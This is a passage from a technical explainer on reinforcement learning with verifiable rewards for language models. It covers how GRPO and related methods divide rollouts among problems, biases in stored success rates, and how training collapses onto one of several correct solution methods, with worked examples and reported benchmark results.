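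In a separate experiment, giving more weight to easy problems produced the fastest progress early in training, while giving more weight to hard ones worked better later. The final method, A-GRAE, shifts weight from easy to hard problems as the model's success rate rises, and reduces the weight of correct rollouts while that rate is still low. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, it raised GRPO's pass@256 from 46.7% to 56.7%, or from 14 problems to 17. Pass@1 rose by only one point, from 10.3% to 11.3%.

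### From never solved to solved

Some hard problems go unsolved for a long time and then quickly become easy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found long plateaus followed by sudden jumps in models from two families, on tasks that included writing programs to simulate bouncing balls. In the two-response model, this can happen without any sudden insight. With groups of eight, GRPO's average push on the log-odds is about 80 times as strong at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.001, so progress is very slow until p has risen a little, and then speeds up.

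Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a jump is coming. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for ten steps on a fixed set of 1,024 problems, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. They recorded each problem's time to first positive, the first step at which at least one rollout succeeded. They counted a negative-to-positive transition whenever a problem went from no successes to at least one. Finally, they restarted training twice from the step with the most transitions, changing only the random draws, and checked each problem with 64 rollouts.

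In one version, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, an average of about 118 became solved and 103 became unsolved. Many of these changes may be due to luck. If the chance of solving a problem stays at 1% per attempt, there is a 25% chance that all 64 attempts fail in one check and at least one succeeds in the next, and the same chance of the reverse. A first success is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything, although it gives GRPO something to reinforce.

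Zhu and colleagues found that uncertainty in failed responses tended to be more concentrated near the start if the model later solved the problem than if it did not. To measure this, they calculated the effective number of options the model was choosing between at each token (the exponential of the entropy of its most likely next tokens). They then divided the average over the first 20% of the response by the average over the whole response.

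The signal was weak on programming problems, where it was measured with a similar ratio for the first half of each response. A problem that the model was about to solve had a higher ratio than one that it was not in roughly 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

Their method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO), uses the ratio to give a signal to groups where every rollout fails. It rescales the ratios within the group to run from 0 to 1 and uses their negatives as advantages. Mixed groups get the usual GRPO advantages. NAPO therefore gives the heaviest penalties to the failures that look most promising. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model is still uncertain in those responses, so a penalty can easily move it to an alternative, whereas a penalty on a confident mistake has little effect. In Yu and colleagues' simplified policy, these penalties would also make C negative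 and so raise the scores of responses that the model did not sample.

With the Qwen model, NAPO improved success over many attempts more than success on a single attempt:

| Test set | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, NAPO | pass@256, GRPO | pass@256, NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.3% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 73.5% | 71.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

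Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the gains at 256 attempts are three extra problems in 2024 and two in 2025, few enough to be due to chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, pass@256 rose from 33.3% to 37.8% on AIME 2024 but fell from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2025.

Ranking failures seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues gave every rollout in an all-failed group the same small penalty, pass@256 on AIME 2024 was 17.5 points lower than with NAPO. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that a small model did not learn when its only rewards were penalties for wrong answers.

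### Progress through related problems

Tang and colleagues write that a model trained only on its own rollouts can never learn to solve a problem that it could not solve at the start in a reasonable number of attempts. But all problems share the model's parameters, so practice on one can raise the success rate p on another that has not yet given any signal.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved that training on shorter problems can make longer ones learnable in a simplified one-layer transformer. The model already knows how to carry out each step and must learn which step comes next. If it gets each step right with a margin Δ over chance, it solves a problem of L steps with probability about Δ^L. At Δ = 0.5, that is 3% for five steps and 0.003% for fifteen. If practice on five-step problems raises Δ to 0.95, and the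 same margin applies to longer problems, the success rate on fifteen steps rises to 46%. In the theorem the margin is smaller on longer problems, so progress depends on the gaps between problem lengths. With moderate gaps, the model starts to improve on the next length before it has finished learning the current one, but with large gaps there is a long plateau first.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on five-digit numbers stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 steps. When the training problems mixed number lengths with small gaps between them, such as every length from three to nine digits, the models learned one length after another, and accuracy eventually rose even on the longest. Accuracy on the longest stayed at zero when the gaps were large, such as in a mixture of three, six and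 nine digits.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that the easier problems must also require the right skill. They trained a model of the same size to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found a correct path with the plain policy gradient or with any of three methods designed to cope better with rare rewards. When they made half of the training graphs smaller, with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the large ones too, using the plain policy gradient. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones.

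Training on even easier graphs did not help. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try only two branches before answering. On graphs with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never backtrack from a dead end. Training on an equal mix of all four kinds of graph worked, so on this task the designer did not need to know in advance which easier graphs would help.

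## How should a fixed number of attempts be divided among problems?

GRPO usually gives every problem the same number of rollouts, whether the model solves it half the time or once in a hundred tries. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for better ways to divide a fixed number of them among problems. The best division depends on what the rollouts are for and on the problems' success rates, which aren't known in advance.

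### Measuring accuracy and improving it

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's average success rate on a set of problems. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for use in surveys, gives the most precise answer for a fixed number of rollouts. It samples equally large groups in proportion to their standard deviations, and here each problem counts as one group. With B problems and n_i rollouts on problem i, the estimated average has variance

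(1/B²) Σ σ_i² / n_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the reward on problem i. One more rollout on that problem lowers the sum by about σ_i²/n_i². If this reduction were larger for one problem than for another, moving a rollout between them would help. At the best division the reductions are equal, so n_i is proportional to σ_i.

A reward of 0 or 1 with success probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01. With 120 rollouts and two such problems, Neyman allocation gives about 100 to the problem with p = 0.5 and 20 to the one with p = 0.01.

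Training uses rollouts to estimate a gradient, and the best way to divide them depends on the objective. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) calculated which division makes the gradient least noisy, assuming that single responses produce gradients of similar size on every problem. If training maximises the average of p, each problem's share should again be proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Maximising the average of log p divides each problem's gradient by p, which magnifies the noise on hard problems, so each share should instead be proportional to √((1 − p)/p), which gives about 11 and 109 rollouts.

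An allocation proportional to 1/p instead uses the number of rollouts to set each problem's weight. If every rollout counts equally in the update, a problem with ten times as many rollouts has ten times the influence. Sampling in proportion to 1/p therefore turns the plain gradient into the gradient of log p without explicit weighting. This allocation gives the two problems about 2 and 118 rollouts.

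| Rollouts proportional to | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Standard error of the average success rate | Chance of a success on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 60 | 60 | 3.3 points | 45% |
| √(p(1 − p)) (Neyman) | 100 | 20 | 2.7 points | 18% |
| √((1 − p)/p) | 11 | 109 | 7.6 points | 67% |
| 1/p | 2 | 118 | 17.7 points | 69% |

Neyman allocation gives the best measurement but is the least likely to find a correct answer to the hard problem. The 1/p rule is only slightly more likely to find one than the √((1 − p)/p) rule, and it leaves just two rollouts for the medium problem. Half the time, those two rollouts have the same result and give no signal.

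### Measuring each problem before training on it

One way to deal with the unknown success rates is to measure them first. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, did this for RAFT, a method that samples several responses to each problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. They bound the variance of RAFT's gradient by

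Σ G_i² / (p_i n_i)

where G_i is the typical size of the gradient from a correct response. The bound is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i/√p_i. But some problems are far beyond the model or have a wrong answer key, and this rule would spend a great deal on them. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty for very low success rates. With their settings, the rule becomes

n_i ∝ G_i / √(p_i + 0.001/p_i)

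If gradients are equally large, a problem gets the most rollouts when p is about 0.03, 2.8 times as many as at p = 0.5. At p = 0.001, it gets only 0.7 times as many as at p = 0.5.

Their method, GVM-RAFT, repeats a cycle of about ten training steps. At the start of each cycle, the model attempts each of the cycle's problems a few times, and the algorithm uses the results to estimate p_i and G_i. It then applies the formula, generates the training rollouts and updates the model. The allocation also works with GRPO.

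On a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the new allocation raised average accuracy over five test sets from 36.4% to 39.6% for an improved version of RAFT, and from 38.1% to 40.4% for GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, both gains were below one percentage point. With eight preliminary rollouts per problem and an average of eight for training, the smaller model needed about half as many update steps to learn as much. But the preliminary rollouts doubled the number generated per step, so the total number of rollouts was about the same. With 32 of each, the model needed about a quarter as many steps and half as many rollouts.

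Eight preliminary rollouts are also too few to estimate a hard problem's success rate. At p = 0.01, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail, and the formula then gives the problem no training rollouts.

### Sampling until there is something to learn from

Xiong and colleagues designed Reinforce-Ada to avoid these false zeros. One version estimates each problem's success rate, p, from earlier visits to that problem or with a small network. It allocates rollouts in proportion to 1/√p, subject to a minimum and a maximum, and multiplies the gradient by another 1/√p. Together, the two factors give the 1/p weight of the log p objective.

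The other version needs no estimate beforehand. The model attempts every problem in the batch in rounds, and a problem drops out once it has produced enough correct responses. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average to produce one success, so harder problems get more attempts. A balanced variant keeps sampling each problem until it has enough correct and enough incorrect responses. In the experiments, each problem got at most 32 attempts, and the update used only four of them, half correct and half incorrect where possible. The baseline was the success rate over all the attempts.

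The balanced variant did best overall. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Rollouts generated per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 46.1% |
| Reinforce-Ada, estimated success rates | about 8 | 46.5% |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | about 8 to 10 | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.3% |

With a similar number of rollouts, estimating success rates added 0.4 points and balanced sampling added about 1.5. On three other models, balanced sampling beat GRPO with four rollouts by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but it also generated more rollouts. Xiong and colleagues did not report results for larger GRPO groups on those models.

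Balanced sampling also took more time per training step than GRPO with groups of four: 2.8 times as long on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. Part of the extra time is spent waiting for the slowest response in every round, and better software could shorten that wait. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether GRPO would catch up if it trained for the same number of hours.

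Late in training, when the model solves most problems, the balanced variant spends more and more rollouts looking for rare failures. The balanced variant still beat the variant that waits only for successes by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four models, even though nearly solved problems have little room to improve. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the failures keep the model from becoming overconfident in a single way of solving a problem.

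### Dividing a budget over a whole run

A run usually goes through its problems several times, in passes called epochs. CERO, a method from *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026), allows rollouts saved in one epoch to be used in another.

CERO describes its uncertainty about each success rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to summarise successes and failures. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which start at 1 and go up by one for every success and every failure respectively. A problem's score is the expected value of p(1 − p):

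q = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1))

An untested problem scores 0.167. Four successes in eight attempts raise the score to 0.227, while eight failures lower it to 0.082 and 64 failures lower it to 0.015. CERO therefore prioritizes problems of medium difficulty, unlike Reinforce-Ada, which prioritizes hard ones. CERO sets the value of n rollouts on a problem to 1 − exp(−ηqn), where η is a constant, so each additional rollout adds less value than the one before.

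CERO divides the budget by giving each problem a priority and comparing it with one threshold for the whole run. A problem gets the maximum number of rollouts if its priority exceeds the threshold, and none otherwise. The threshold rises when the run is using rollouts too fast. A problem's priority tends to fall after it receives rollouts and rises while it waits, up to a ceiling proportional to q.

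Zong and colleagues proved that the gap in value between CERO's division of attempts and the best possible one grows no faster than the square root of the number of epochs. The theorem assumes that each problem's score stays fixed, but in real training the scores change as the model learns.

CERO scored 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than ordinary GRPO in average accuracy over four competition test sets. The comparison used four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and about 18,000 training problems, and CERO did better in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and test set. This is stronger evidence than a speed-up measured in training steps, because CERO uses no more rollouts in total than GRPO would, and each allocation takes less than a second to compute. But three of the test sets contain only 30 problems each, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

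### Filtering problems and rollouts

Simpler methods decide only which problems to use. DAPO keeps only problems with both correct and incorrect attempts and samples more problems until the batch is full, so it still uses compute on attempts it discards. AdaRFT, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses problems before generating any attempts. It trains on those closest to a target difficulty, which rises when the model succeeds more than about half the time and falls when it succeeds less. Bae and colleagues' online difficulty filtering measures success rates during training and keeps problems in a middle range. Zong and colleagues cite a theorem from that work linking the gap between a policy and the best one it could reach to p(1 − p), which is largest when the success rate p is 0.5.

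Choosing problems of medium difficulty does not always beat choosing at random. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Random choice gave an average accuracy of 62.5% on two versions of the game, while three existing selection methods gave 61.9%, 63.4% and 63.8%. Their method, which predicts how difficult each problem will be after the next update, gave 65.4%.

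Lu and colleagues instead choose among rollouts that the model has already generated. Their bandit describes each rollout with ten numbers, such as its reward, advantage and age, and a small network uses them to predict how much training on that rollout would help. One version keeps the rollouts with the highest predictions in each group, and another picks from a store of recent rollouts. With some probability, the bandit takes the newest rollout instead of the one with the highest prediction, so that it keeps trying fresh data.

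The bandit's reward is the rise in the model's average score from one batch to the next, minus a penalty if the model's outputs become too random. The bandit divides this reward among the chosen rollouts in proportion to the size of their advantages. The reward is noisy because consecutive batches contain different problems, but the method still improved three training algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO, on six mathematics benchmarks. It makes better use of existing rollouts, but it cannot supply a correct response when every rollout in a group is wrong.

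### Why stored success rates are biased

The stored success rates that some methods rely on become biased when past results determine what to sample next, even if the model does not change. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that each arm's average is too low in expectation if the learner samples an arm more readily the better its results look, and if the results of an arm it passes over do not affect its choice among the others.

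The smallest example has two arms, A and B, which each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, like fair coins. The learner pulls each arm once and then pulls the leader again, breaking ties at random. Four first results are equally likely:

| First result of A | First result of B | Third pull | Expected final average of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | A or B | 0.875 |
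| 0 | 0 | A or B | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although A's true average is 0.5. By symmetry, the same is true of B. The mean is too low because a lucky first result tends to lead to another pull, which brings the average back towards 0.5, while an unlucky one tends not to be followed by a pull that could correct it.

More data does not always remove the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy learner with two arms whose true averages were 1 and 0.75. After 1,000 pulls, its estimates were still about 0.2 too low. It had often permanently stopped pulling an arm after a few bad results.

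In RLVR the bias can be upward or downward, because many allocation rules give more attempts to problems that look hard. If the third pull in the example went to the arm with the worse result, each average would be 0.5625. A rule that gives more attempts to medium problems leaves extreme estimates uncorrected in both directions, so some problems continue to look impossible and others solved.

Stopping after a success also biases the estimate upwards. If the model attempts a problem with p = 0.1 until it first succeeds, the fraction of correct attempts averages about 26%. Reinforce-Ada's version of this rule has a smaller bias because it finishes each round of attempts and limits the total number.

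The model also changes between estimates. Wen and colleagues bound the error of a predictor that learns from the latest results, and their bound includes a term proportional to the learning rate. More data cannot remove this term, because the data come from the model before its latest update.

### How an unlucky zero can remove a problem

The most harmful error is a false zero. A problem with p = 0.1 is quite useful for training, but 43% of the time all eight rollouts in a group fail, giving a measured success rate of zero. If the algorithm then drops the problem and updates its estimate only from training rollouts, the estimate stays at zero even if the model later learns to solve the problem through practice on related ones.

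Filtering can discard solvable problems before training begins. Xiong and colleagues removed every problem that the base model failed in all 16 attempts. Such a filter removes about 19% of problems that the model has a 10% chance of solving on each attempt, and about 85% of those with a 1% chance.

A prior keeps the estimate from being zero. If the record starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, eight real failures give an estimate of 1/10. A rule proportional to 1/√p then gives the problem about 2.2 times as many rollouts as a problem with p = 0.5, instead of none. Reinforce-Ada also shrinks a problem's old counts each time it visits the problem, so early failures gradually lose their influence. A prior is not enough if the algorithm skips every problem whose estimate is below some cut-off, because a nonzero estimate can still fall below it.

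Forced re-testing solves that problem as Robbins's scheduled coin tosses do. If every dropped problem gets eight new attempts in each epoch, a problem with p = 0.1 has only an 8% chance of failing all 24 attempts over three epochs. For a problem with p = 0.01, the chance is 79%, so re-testing is much less effective for very hard problems unless the model improves.

Another remedy is to choose some problems at random. If a run has 10,000 problems and reserves 100 places in each batch for random ones, each problem gets a random visit about once every 100 steps. In *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021) adjust the amount of random choice to the evidence. Their algorithm, for experiments with two treatments, draws a plausible success rate for each treatment given the results so far. If the two rates are close, it assigns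 the next participant at random, and otherwise it follows Thompson's rule. It therefore explores most when a wrong choice would lower the success rate only slightly.

Random choice also makes it possible to correct the averages by giving more weight to results that the algorithm was unlikely to collect. This removes the bias but adds a lot of noise. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, the corrected averages had 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the uncorrected ones. If the estimates are used only to choose the next problems, a small bias may be preferable to the added noise.

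### What concentrated sampling can lose

Xiong and colleagues found that the average reward per attempt eventually fell when they allocated attempts in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate on a problem, instead of the more moderate 1/√p. Hard problems took up most of the attempts, leaving too few for easier ones.

A filter can cause losses as well. Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a hard set of problems, each of which the base model had solved only once or twice in 16 attempts. They then grouped 5,000 of these by the base model's success rate in a new measurement:

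| Base model's success rate | Number of problems | Base model | GRPO | DAPO | Reinforce-Ada, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 0% | 34.1% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Up to 20% | 3,082 | 8.9% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| 20 to 50% | 870 | 29.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
| Over 50% | 63 | 61.5% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 71.5% |

DAPO made the model worse on the easiest problems, probably because it discards groups in which every rollout succeeds. There were only 63 such problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Balanced sampling did best in every row, which suggests that an algorithm can spend extra effort on hard problems without harming easy ones if it also collects failures on the easy ones. These accuracies are on training problems, so the gains on unseen problems may differ.

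CERO and Reinforce-Ada both beat GRPO even though they favour different problems. The exact formula for allocating attempts may therefore matter less than avoiding groups that give no signal, which both methods do. Zong and colleagues found that CERO kept a larger share of groups with both correct and incorrect attempts than GRPO throughout training. The difference was especially large late in training, when GRPO was using many rollouts on problems the model had already learned.

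None of these methods helps much with the hardest problems. GVM-RAFT and CERO assign them fewer attempts by design, and at p = 0.001 even Reinforce-Ada's maximum of 32 attempts has only a 3% chance of producing a success. Adding a hint or a partial solution, which changes the problem itself, may be a better use of the budget than more attempts.

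## Which of several correct solutions does training keep?

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives every correct response the same reward, however the model reached it. Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation with the quadratic formula in 30% of its rollouts, solves it by factoring in 10%, and makes the same mistake in the other 60%. Its success probability p is 0.4. The formula and factoring earn the same reward, but the plain policy gradient and GRPO both make the model rely more and more on the formula.

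*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, if the objective is reward alone, every way of dividing probability among correct responses is equally good. Which correct responses training keeps therefore depends on the path it takes.

### Why the more common method gains more

Give each of the three solution modes (formula, factoring and mistake) its own score, and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities. The plain policy gradient changes the score of mode i at the rate π_i(r_i − p), where π_i is the mode's probability and r_i its reward:

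- formula: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18
- factoring: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06
- mistake: 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24

The formula's score rises three times as fast because the model samples it three times as often and every success earns the same credit. The ratio of the two probabilities depends on the difference between their scores, so it grows too, from 3 to about 3.4 after one update with a learning rate of 1. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) proved in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the logarithm of π_i/π_j changes at the rate π_i a_i − π_j a_j, where π is a mode's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward.

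Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the corresponding equation for GRPO with very large groups. With a perfect verifier, the share y_j of correct responses that belong to mode j changes at the rate

dy_j/dt = η √(p(1 − p)) y_j (y_j − Σ y_k²)

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the correct modes. This is a replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A mode's share grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares. In the example the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the sum is 0.625, so the formula gains and factoring loses. With three modes at 45%, 40% and 15%, the threshold is 38.5%, so the second mode also gains at first, but it later shrinks as the leader pushes the threshold up. Unless two modes tie for the lead, the one that starts with the largest share ends up with everything. Incorrect modes do the opposite and even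 out, because the most common mistake receives the most penalties.

For the quadratic equation, the plain gradient and GRPO follow the same path at different speeds:

| Success rate | Formula | Factoring | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 38.7% | 11.3% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 8 to 1 |
| 99% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 24 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 to 1 |

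Factoring becomes slightly more common at first, because training shifts probability from the mistake to both methods. Most of its decline comes after the model already solves the problem almost every time. The decline starts earlier if the wrong responses contain many different mistakes. If the same 60% is spread evenly over a very large number of mistakes, factoring is down to 2.4% by the time the success rate reaches 90%.

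In a simulation of GRPO with three correct responses, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that one response gained virtually all the probability within 300 steps. The collapse was faster and more predictable when the starting probabilities were more uneven.

Rad and colleagues found an exception to Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse does not depend on the learning algorithm. The natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities rather than in scores, leaves the ratio between equally rewarded modes unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Rad and colleagues' experiments tested their predictions about verifier errors, but not this one. In a real language model, shared parameters could also make factoring more or less likely as training reinforces the formula.

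### What a penalty for drifting preserves

The penalty that many versions of GRPO subtract for drifting from the base model is β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exact optimum of this objective. Each response's probability is proportional to

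(base model's probability) × exp(reward / β)

The probabilities of both correct methods change by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1. With the penalty at β = 0.2, the optimum is 74% formula, 25% factoring and 1% mistake. Without the penalty, training reaches the same success rate with 95% formula and 4% factoring.

In practice the penalty is often too weak to hold the ratio, because β can be as low as 0.001. A model that always uses the formula and a model that keeps the 3-to-1 ratio can both be right every time. The first model's penalty is larger by only β log(4/3), or about 0.0003 at that value of β, which a 0.03 percentage point gain in success rate would offset. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this kind of penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but does little to keep the model from abandoning responses that the reference model produces.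 In its experiments, the model narrowed to fewer modes despite the penalty, and accuracy on competition problems fell.

### When one method is more reliable

So far, both methods have always given the right answer. But a model can choose a sound method and still make a mistake carrying it out. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) therefore splits a response into two steps. The model first picks a reasoning pattern, which then leads to a correct answer with a fixed success rate.

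With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each pattern's original probability by exp(success rate / β), then normalizes. At β = 0.001, a difference of one percentage point in success rate changes the ratio of two patterns' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. If factoring always worked and the formula worked 99% of the time, the optimal policy would use factoring more than 99.9% of the time, even though the base model preferred the formula. The 3-to-1 ratio would remain only if the two methods had almost exactly the same success rate.

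Without a penalty, Chen, Li and Zou proved for two kinds of starting point that training eventually settles on the most reliable pattern. It does so quickly if the model's overall success rate already exceeds the success rate of every other pattern. Otherwise, a good but inferior pattern can get in the way. Suppose a model has three patterns:

| Pattern | Success rate | Starting probability | Initial change in score |
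|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90% | 5% | 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.63) = 0.014 |
| Second-best | 80% | 70% | 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.63) = 0.119 |
| Poor | 10% | 25% | 0.25 × (0.10 − 0.63) = −0.133 |

The overall success rate is 63%. The second-best pattern gains on the best one at first, and its score starts to fall only when the overall success rate passes 80%. The theorem's upper bound on this delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer, although the true delay may be much shorter. A run can end before the best pattern takes over. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on examples of the best pattern makes that pattern more common at the start, which shortens the delay.

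In experiments on Countdown, long arithmetic, and harder problems in number theory and geometry, RLVR shifted the models towards patterns with higher success rates. The success rate of an individual pattern stayed about the same only sometimes, most clearly on Countdown, so the assumption of fixed success rates is only partly realistic. For most tasks another language model sorted the responses into patterns, which adds some uncertainty.

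### How long a rare success takes to spread

Rad and colleagues also solved the equation for how fast the success rate rises when there is one correct and one incorrect mode. They use p for the chance of failure. With p as the chance of success, their equation becomes

dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

and the time needed to go from a starting success rate p₀ to 50% is

t = (2/η) × (1 − 2p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀))

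This gives about 20/η for p₀ = 0.01 and 200/η for p₀ = 0.0001, so a success that is 100 times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread. If p₀ is exactly zero, the success rate never changes. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot reliably extend a model beyond what it can already do, but their equation leaves out how practice on related problems can help.

The factor of ten also assumes that groups are large enough to contain successes. With groups of eight, the average update to the log-odds of a rare success is proportional to p instead of √p. The same two-mode model takes nearly 90 times as long when p starts at 0.0001 as when it starts at 0.01.

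### Groups that miss the rare method

Small groups can also miss a rare correct method while reinforcing a common one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. If a correct method has probability τ, the chance that a group is mixed but does not contain that method is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance of missing the method, and the other two remove the groups that are entirely correct or entirely incorrect. With an overall success rate of 40%, the chances are:

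| Group size | Method with probability 10% | Method with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 8 | 41% | 91% |
| 32 | 3% | 72% |
| 256 | under 0.1% | 8% |

The risk is highest at intermediate group sizes. Very small groups are often not mixed, so they change the model less, and very large groups usually contain the rare method.

In the three-mode example, groups that miss factoring do not change the average direction of training, because the groups that contain it make up for them. They do add randomness, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. When several correct methods start out about equally common, chance can give one of them a lead that training then amplifies. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct responses rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes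 it became concentrated on far fewer correct responses.

The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − m)^γ, where m is the fraction of the group that is correct. With γ = 0.5, a group with two successes in eight keeps 87% of its usual weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. This helps because it slows training at high success rates, where factoring loses most of its probability. It does not specifically reward rare methods, and on a single problem with very large groups, it changes the speed of training but not the path.

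Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its results over six mathematics test sets:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% |
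| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO with groups of eight matched the pass@256 of groups of 32, using a quarter of the rollouts. Much of the gain may come from smaller updates. A lower learning rate, chosen to match F-GRPO's average update size, recovered 5.1 points of the 6.2-point gain. The KL penalty did better still on pass@256 but worse on pass@1. Across three models and three training algorithms, F-GRPO's weighting raised pass@256 by between 0.3 and 8.1 points, with no loss in average pass@1 on mathematics.

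More direct evidence comes from correct solutions that the base model was unlikely to write. Training lowered their log-probability by 0.68 with GRPO and by 0.46 with F-GRPO, both with groups of eight.

### Favouring what the model learned first

A model's pass@256 can drop even if the model hasn't lost alternative methods. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes that each had only one accepted path, and pass@k still dropped early in training. The model had no alternative solutions to lose, so it must have become worse at some of the mazes.

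Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute such losses to primacy bias, meaning that what a network learns first tends to limit what it learns later. They trained a small network to classify images, with some classes much more common than others, and then trained it further with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for each correct label. Pass@k fell during GRPO if the network had this earlier training, but not if it started from random parameters. The more uneven the class frequencies in the earlier training, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes.

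They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems of different difficulty for 512 steps and measured pass@128 on three test sets:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three test sets, while training on hard problems raised it on two of them, by about one point at most. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model lost the ability to solve easier problems. But pass@128 kept rising on problems that the base model had never solved in their tests. An average over all problems can therefore hide progress on the hardest ones.

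Nguyen and colleagues suggest that RLVR has trouble with hard problems because it keeps the model too close to its starting point. They approximated several released models with a linear formula around their base models. The approximation closely matched the models trained with RLVR (KL divergence of at most 0.125), but not the two models fine-tuned on worked examples (12.7 and 17.9). This is good evidence that RLVR changed those models relatively little, but it does not establish that staying close to the base model makes hard problems difficult to learn.

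### When lost diversity matters

Losing factoring does no harm on the quadratic equation itself, because the formula also gives the right answer. Losing a method can even help if the method is unreliable, as when training moves a model away from a pattern that succeeds only 10% of the time.

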